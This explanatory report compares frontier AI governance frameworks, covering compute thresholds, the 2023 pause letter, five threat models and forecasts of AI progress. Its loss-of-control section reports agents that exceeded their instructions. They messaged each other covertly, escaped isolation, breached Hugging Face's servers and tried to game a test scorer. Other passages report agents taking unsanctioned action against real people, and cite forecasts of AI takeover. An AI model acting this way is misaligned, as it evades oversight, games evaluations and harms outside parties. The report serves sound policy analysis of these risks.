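# Frameworks for governing frontier AI compared: threat models, timelines and international institutions

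## The parts of a governance framework

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, international agreements, company rules and public bodies through which people try to direct the development and use of the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, companies, campaigners and governments have published many conflicting plans for it. Some would outlaw the next major step in AI. Others would slow it down, threaten rivals who attempt it, impose safety requirements on it, or speed it up at home to stay ahead of other countries. Much of the conflict comes from disagreement about which harm to prevent, when action must start and end, and how much to ask of international institutions.

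### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program that only plays chess, a single frontier system can write software, summarise a contract and plan a trip. The boundary moves as the technology improves, so a frontier system of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, therefore defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no fixed size threshold. It also includes agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

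Few companies can afford to build frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. Together they probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power. China's six leading AI firms compete with them while earning about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Rules are easier to target when there are so few developers, although the computing power that others control leaves room for newcomers.

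The core of such a system is a model, a network of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a first stage of training that runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by a cheaper stage of refinement. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

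Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as one addition or one multiplication. It measures a total, like the distance a car has covered, and should not be confused with the speed of a chip. A rough calculation takes three inputs:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

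Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second deliver about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds). This matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in early 2023. Epoch AI based this low-precision estimate on the hardware and the length of the run. When developers publish too little for such a calculation, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. In its own checks, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

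Regulators like training compute as a measure because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins. According to Epoch AI, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". A compute cap goes further and sets a legal limit on the training compute of a single model. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after initial training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question. A model can therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold or cap on its initial training compute.

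Developers also differ in how they release models. Most of the leading American companies keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. This gives users flexibility and makes it easier for researchers to collaborate, but users can also strip out the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) pointed out. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Any plan that relies on supervising a few companies has to account for people using open-weight models outside that supervision.

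Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026, describes the complete form as a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point and might never reach it. Partial forms already exist, since AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build it. A rule against the complete form would therefore not affect current practice, while a rule against AI assistance in AI research would stop work that goes on every day.

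### What a framework contains

A framework is a proposal that combines a view of the danger with a schedule, measures and the bodies that would carry them out. It has five parts.

A governance framework starts from a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a particular harm, by what steps, and using which AI capability. One threat model might describe a terrorist who uses a downloaded model to help make a pathogen. Another might describe loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' and users' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Someone worried about the terrorist will first consider who can obtain the model and the laboratory materials. Loss of control calls for different remedies because the danger may begin inside the company, before any release.

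The second part is a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability, and the third is a policy schedule, meaning the dates, triggers, rates or durations that a framework recommends for its measures. A forecast does not determine a schedule, though people often confuse the two. Two governments that both forecast superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by 2030 can reasonably choose different schedules. One may act at once because treaties take years to negotiate, while the other may wait for a warning sign because it fears that early rules will be badly designed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": early action can lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for firm data can leave society exposed. A complete schedule also covers how a restriction ends, either on a fixed date or through a relaxation condition, which loosens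 the restriction once developers or governments have met it.

A framework also includes measures, such as compute caps, safety audits, licences, legal liability or export controls, and the bodies responsible for them. These bodies may be AI companies, national regulators, courts, or an international organisation with inspectors. Where several parties restrain themselves together, someone also has to handle verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

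The literature review *Advanced AI governance* sorts research in the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies which actors can influence AI and how, and work that argues for particular policies, from pauses and licensing to treaties and new international institutions. It also describes how people who favour different policies often hold different views of how the technology will develop, who will build it and when governments can act effectively. Two experts may therefore disagree about a ban because their forecasts differ.

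### An example: the 2023 pause letter

The best-known early proposal is an open letter published on March 22, 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's staff drafted it in consultation with outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it.

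The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) has a broad threat model. It warns of propaganda flooding information channels, of machines taking over jobs, including fulfilling ones, and of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It traces these dangers to a race between labs whose products nobody can reliably understand or control. It gives no dated forecast. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, assumes only that human-level AI is possible and will come sooner than many had expected.

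During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The drafters also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue. The labs were responsible first, but governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly.

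The proposed six-month pause applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which had no agreed meaning. The Future of Life Institute later suggested that a threshold of training compute could stand in for it. The schedule was the weakest part. The organisers said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the work they wanted done would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause's length therefore suited the concern about competition better than the work itself. The drafters also did not say what should happen after the six months. They wrote that powerful systems should go ahead only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, but they did not name anyone to make that judgement.

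Three years after the 2023 open letter proposing a pause, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. By that standard, the letter included little beyond a start and a minimum length. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" but didn't explain how one lab could check on another. An open letter need not be as detailed as a treaty, but a lab willing to comply would have had to work out most of the terms itself.

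No pause followed. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). The letter had more than 30,000 signatures when the six months ended, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Developers later went well beyond GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times its figure for GPT-4.

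The letter did better at changing the debate than at securing a pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should slow down. In the months after the letter, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and Britain called the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park that November. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with helping to make fears about AI respectable. It is harder to say how much the letter caused. The EU's AI Act, for example, was already under discussion, with the institute's support, when the letter appeared.

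The letter also drew criticism. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Other critics thought the signatories were exaggerating what language models could do. The organisers' aims also shifted. By September, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was speaking of "slowing down" through the British summit, and dismissed the White House commitments as "not nearly up to the task". In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, a relaxation condition that replaced the letter's six months.

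### Five families of proposals, and why the choice presses now

The plans that have appeared since then fall into five families. A ban would prohibit the development of superintelligence until people can show that it is safe. Under a negotiated slowdown, the United States and China would agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance. Pacing would limit how fast capabilities improve without stopping development, and its supporters want leading companies and democratic governments to begin. Deterrence with national advantage aims to keep one's own country ahead and discourage rivals from seeking dominance, in one version by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Regulation with resilience places duties on developers and prepares society to withstand the harms those duties don't prevent, but largely leaves the speed of development alone. The families overlap somewhat, and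 some governments and companies borrow from more than one.

By December 2026 the choice among frameworks had become more urgent than it was in 2023, partly because AI was doing a good deal of AI research. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. In mid-August OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

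Companies have also begun to halt parts of their own work. OpenAI did so in 2026, on terms it wrote itself. In July it found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on its newest models intended for deployment. In August it placed extra restrictions on a model called Astra, and computing power shifted to other models. Over the following week, growth in the use of those models offset about 85% of the fall in work on Astra. Restricting one model therefore need not reduce the total amount of AI training by much.

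Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. In hacking and other cyber skills, the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A six-month pause that bound only the leading closed developers would now outlast the average gap, although followers who learn by imitating the leaders' models might slow down too. In 2023, the pause organisers could still argue that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

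Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The public institutions that might do the checking have limited capacity. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

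## What could go wrong: the threat models

How much those gaps in public capacity matter depends on the harm a government wants to prevent. A complete threat model specifies the actor, the AI capability, the steps that lead to the harm, the harm itself and how far it could be reversed. The easier the damage is to reverse, the more room there is to learn from mistakes. Courts and regulators can deal with many cyberattacks afterwards, because a company can reset stolen passwords and compensate its customers. But a policy against engineered epidemics has to work before a pathogen spreads, since nobody can recall it afterwards.

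A list of risks is less specific than a threat model. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place cyberattacks under malicious use. A government can use such a list to check that it has overlooked nothing, but not to decide whom to regulate. A lone fraudster and a military intelligence service can both carry out cyberattacks, and AI agents have now done so without being told to. A forecast that AI will be able to breach well-defended networks by a certain year also leaves out who will use that capability and what will follow.

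Most of the frameworks rest on one or more of five threat models: loss of control, misuse by individuals or groups, conflict between states, concentration of power, and gradual social and economic harm.

### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system causes harm that no person needs to have intended. A developer trains a capable system that pursues goals the developer did not intend. While working, the system gains access to computers, credentials or money that its task does not require. Its overseers notice too late or cannot stop it. In the severe form, the system copies itself beyond their reach or disables their means of correcting it, and people never recover control.

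The early steps happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, reached the internet, and began searching other companies' systems for help with their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

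OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The break-in gained them nothing, because the agents had read about a check that OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not include. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behaviour. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

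Human oversight failed for some time. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

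*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported Redwood Research's conclusion that the agents were seeking a high score, not following a longer-term scheme. The agents worked hard to fool the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI similarly blamed cheating that training had rewarded, persistence on hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency for agents to adopt goals from one another. The outside groups had data from little more than that one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and the full extent of the breach from their review. Their conclusion about motive is therefore better supported than any conclusion about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

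People drew very different lessons from the incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had deliberately removed the guardrails and told the models to hack. An expert interviewed by Scientific American expected people to look back on it as an "inflection point" in AI safety, but also thought better planning could have limited the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took it as proof that no company can solve AI safety in secret, and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

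These readings are compatible because only half of the chain took place. The agents exceeded their instructions, gained unauthorised access and went unnoticed for days. OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the weights of the main model involved. The main doubt about loss of control is whether the rest of the chain would follow. A sceptic can argue that a system chasing a test score has no use for lasting power, and that solvable tasks and better isolation would remove the problem. The reply is that control over the scorer, more computing power and freedom from interruption would all help such a system raise its score, so a more capable one might pursue them much further.

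Like OpenAI's, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In September the institute added that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of hacking ability, often with safeguards weakened, so it is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary office work.

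### Misuse by individuals or groups

Misuse starts with people who already want to do harm but lack the skill, staff or time. They obtain a capable model, get round its safeguards or find a copy without any, and use it for the part of the attack they could not manage alone. The harm ranges from theft and network outages, from which victims can often recover, to a biological attack, which nobody could undo.

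In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published the clearest evidence of how much skill a model can supply. It tested models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. The institute spent five months on the range, called Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time.

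According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. A model had first completed the testing institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April.

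A petty criminal could afford those prices but could not buy the same product, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI does not offer that version to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also noted that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows what an attacker with a copy lacking those safeguards might do to a well-built network that nobody is actively defending. It matters most to people who expect such copies to become available.

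Evidence from real attacks is newer and less dramatic. In September, software fixes had reached record numbers without a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The main reason for doubt is that NCSC officials had seen attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness and thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks are also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier. On this evidence, AI has made familiar crimes faster and cheaper but has not yet enabled a catastrophe.

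The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with such weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice with a model could produce a weapon.

### Conflict between states

A state could use AI to attack another, or the race to build AI could start a conflict. In the second case, one country appears close to building a system that would give it a decisive military advantage. Its rivals fear that they will soon be unable to defend themselves, so they rush their own projects, threaten sabotage or strike while they still can, and the crisis escalates. Countries can rebuild after a limited clash, but recovery from a nuclear war might take generations or be impossible.

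The fear that begins this sequence already affects policy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials worry that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind may tolerate catastrophic risks.

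States also seem to be using the technology against one another. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a large espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in late 2025, in which AI did almost all of the work. It also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that urges the United States to speed up its own AI-powered cyber operations, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months.

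The step from espionage to war is the weak point in this threat model. States have spied on each other's computers for decades without fighting over it, and none of these reports describes a military crisis that AI caused. The threat model also depends heavily on what leaders believe about a rival's progress, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### Concentration of power

Rulers and business leaders normally need many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can leak documents, and skilled employees can resign. In this threat model, a company, a faction or a government gains control of AI that can replace those people. It uses the AI to outmanoeuvre competitors, courts or voters, then to watch and suppress anyone who objects. This can happen even if the AI works exactly as its holders intend. The result is hard to reverse because the people with the most reason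 to resist have lost the means to resist.

There is little direct evidence, and the best of it concerns how few people may have access to the most powerful systems. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A private company had a capability of obvious military value that the public could not use. Axios reported that the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, which gave a second small group more control over access.

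The main reason to doubt this threat is that such leads have been short. Several companies compete at the frontier, and open-weight developers follow within months, which leaves little time to turn a technical advantage into political control. Recursive self-improvement could change this if it allowed the leader to pull away. Efforts to prevent misuse can also concentrate power. Anthropic's decision to hold back a dangerous model helps keep it from criminals, but it also leaves a small group with a capability that nobody else has.

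### Gradual social and economic harm

In the last threat model, harm comes from the ordinary adoption of AI rather than from malice or an accident. Employers, governments and consumers adopt AI because it saves each of them time or money, and they come to depend less on other people's work and judgement. Wages and skills may then decline, and citizens whose labour the state no longer needs may have less influence over it. Any one organisation could go back to its old methods, but a whole society would find this much harder because the skills and institutions for doing without AI would have withered.

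The preconditions for these threats are easy to measure. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and found that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. In some countries, more than half the population used it. By June, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a large part of the country's savings now depends on continued investment.

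Those figures show use and dependence, neither of which is a harm in itself. The same systems help in medicine, research and education, and workers may move into new jobs as they did after earlier inventions. Adoption is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues thought it was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where missing out on the benefits may be the more immediate problem. Whether this model justifies strict limits depends on whether societies can adapt as fast as AI is adopted, which usage figures cannot show.

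### Who has to accept limits

A restriction works only if it covers enough of the actors who could cause a disaster on their own, because the risk grows with the number left unrestricted. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a loss-of-control disaster. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If eight stop, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

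Now suppose that 100,000 people have a model capable of helping with a catastrophic attack, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of carrying one out. At least one attack a year is almost certain. If the authorities stop 80% of these people, 20,000 remain, and the chance of at least one attack a year is still about 86%. Governments can therefore reduce the risk much more by restraining most of a small group than by restraining most of a large one.

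The calculation for developers assumes that the two that continue behave as before, but they might gain customers, staff and computing power from the eight that stopped, or take more risks because they now see a chance to win. This is why people who fear loss of control usually want limits on every frontier developer. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading American companies signed a petition stating that competition prevents any single lab from slowing down alone.

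| Threat model | Who has to accept limits | A rule that would miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Every frontier developer | Safety checks that begin only at public release |
| Misuse | Everyone with access to the model | A licence that only the largest companies need |
| Conflict between states | The leading state, and in practice its closest rivals | A domestic safety law that exempts military projects |
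| Concentration of power | Whoever holds the system | Government ownership without independent oversight |
| Gradual harm | Everyone who deploys AI at scale | A single test of each model before release |

If the threat is conflict between states, the leading state is the first that needs to show restraint, because its progress alarms the others. But it has little reason to hold back if a rival a few months behind would overtake it. Guarding against concentration of power requires limits on whoever holds that power, even a government with good intentions. This is a problem for any plan to deal with reckless companies by merging their work into one national project. Such a project would reduce the number of developers who could lose control of a system, but it would leave one group in charge of the most powerful system in the country.

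### One release under five threat models

A company could publish the weights of a model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach abilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face incident. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute cautioned that open developers may not repeat the latest jumps as quickly.

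Under the misuse model this release is close to the worst case, because the company can no longer monitor users, ban them or keep the safeguards in place. The price of running an attack offers little protection either. The institute calculated that one long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government that wants to prevent this misuse has to act before publication, and it needs developers abroad to show the same restraint. After publication it can only strengthen the defences of likely targets and pursue offenders.

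Someone worried about loss of control has a more mixed view. Thousands of people could now run the model as an agent or train it further without a monitoring team, and nobody could shut down every copy. But outside researchers could study its weights directly, which some safety research requires. The most dangerous moment may also have come earlier, while the model was still inside the company. A ban on open release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which involved an internal research model and another that OpenAI kept closed.

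Publishing a model gives away part of the leading state's advantage. This may reassure a rival that feared falling hopelessly behind, but it also gives smaller states and their intelligence services a tool they could not have built. An American ban would not stop all such releases, since the developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are both Chinese.

The release is good news for people who fear concentrated power, because it breaks a monopoly and gives citizens, small companies and other governments something close to what the leading companies have. It protects them only partly, because an organisation with a million chips can run far more copies than a university can. The release has less effect on gradual harm. A cheap model would probably speed up automation, but users who run it on their own machines would not be affected if the supplier changed or withdrew the product.

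Delaying the release of a model's weights could reconcile some of these aims. Defenders would use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else got the weights. The AI Security Institute describes the current gap between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. Its value depends on how defenders use it, and Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

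## Forecasts of AI progress and deadlines for policy

In AI, "timelines" can mean either forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive or schedules for policy. Confusing the two causes trouble because policy can change when those capabilities arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments respond by slowing AI down, such a system may not arrive in 2027, but the forecast will still have been reasonable.

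### Four kinds of schedule

The simplest schedule is one set by the calendar, such as the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 pause letter. Everyone can plan around it without having to measure anything. But it depends heavily on a forecast, since the dangerous capability may arrive before the rule starts or after it ends.

A capability trigger puts a policy measure into effect when AI reaches a specified capability. Anthropic has one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the change. A trigger works equally well whether the capability arrives in 2027 or 2040, provided that someone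 detects it in time.

A limit on the rate of progress restricts how much models may improve over a given period. A regulator might allow no more improvement in a year than developers achieved in 2024. Such a limit would barely affect developers in a slow year but would constrain them heavily once AI began to speed up research. It would delay a dangerous capability without preventing it, and it would require a measure of improvement that developers could not easily manipulate.

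*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an example text for governments that want to prevent superintelligence, would have countries agree not to develop it "by any means". A permanent rule like this can operate without a forecast, although governments would want one before accepting the rule's drawbacks. The draft also includes a capability trigger, which would let an international agency pause an otherwise permitted training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

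### Current forecasts

The forecasts that prominent researchers and commentators gave in November 2026 run from the following year to 2040, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% within a year; near 50% within three years if AI companies do not act |
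| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, recently joined OpenAI's board but gave his estimates as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) report his takeover estimates. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the American military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). His one-in-three estimate, from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), is for what AI could do within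 a year, not what it would do. If a takeover within the year requires a system with those capabilities, the two one-year figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover given that such a system arrives.

Patel, a podcaster, changed his mind during 2026 and now expects superintelligence by 2030, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2027 prediction. They disagreed mainly about whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement runs away. Each generation of AI would use the same stock of chips more efficiently to develop the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident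 that the loop would run that far before it faded. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, its remaining weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, will disappear fairly quickly.

People who agree on a date can also disagree about what follows. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but don't fear catastrophe think the technology will take a long time to transform the physical world. Someone with that view could accept Kokotajlo's date for automated research and still think there are years left to legislate.

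### The record of earlier forecasts

Several recent forecasts underestimated how much AI progress would accelerate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team was surprised when it estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration due to AI "very unexpected" and brought their forecasts forward within days. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had seen only a 50% chance that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

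In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March, though that measurement was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

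One well-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), erred the other way by predicting progress that was too fast. It described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. These forecasters also revise their views often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A law based on the first date would have been out of date before it took effect. This record doesn't test forecasts of an AI takeover, because it mostly covers test scores and other measurable quantities.

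### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Many of the November revisions followed one study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

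The main published measurement uses an index that combines many tests of AI capability. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

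Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That aim is sensible for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full report.

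If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so that their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

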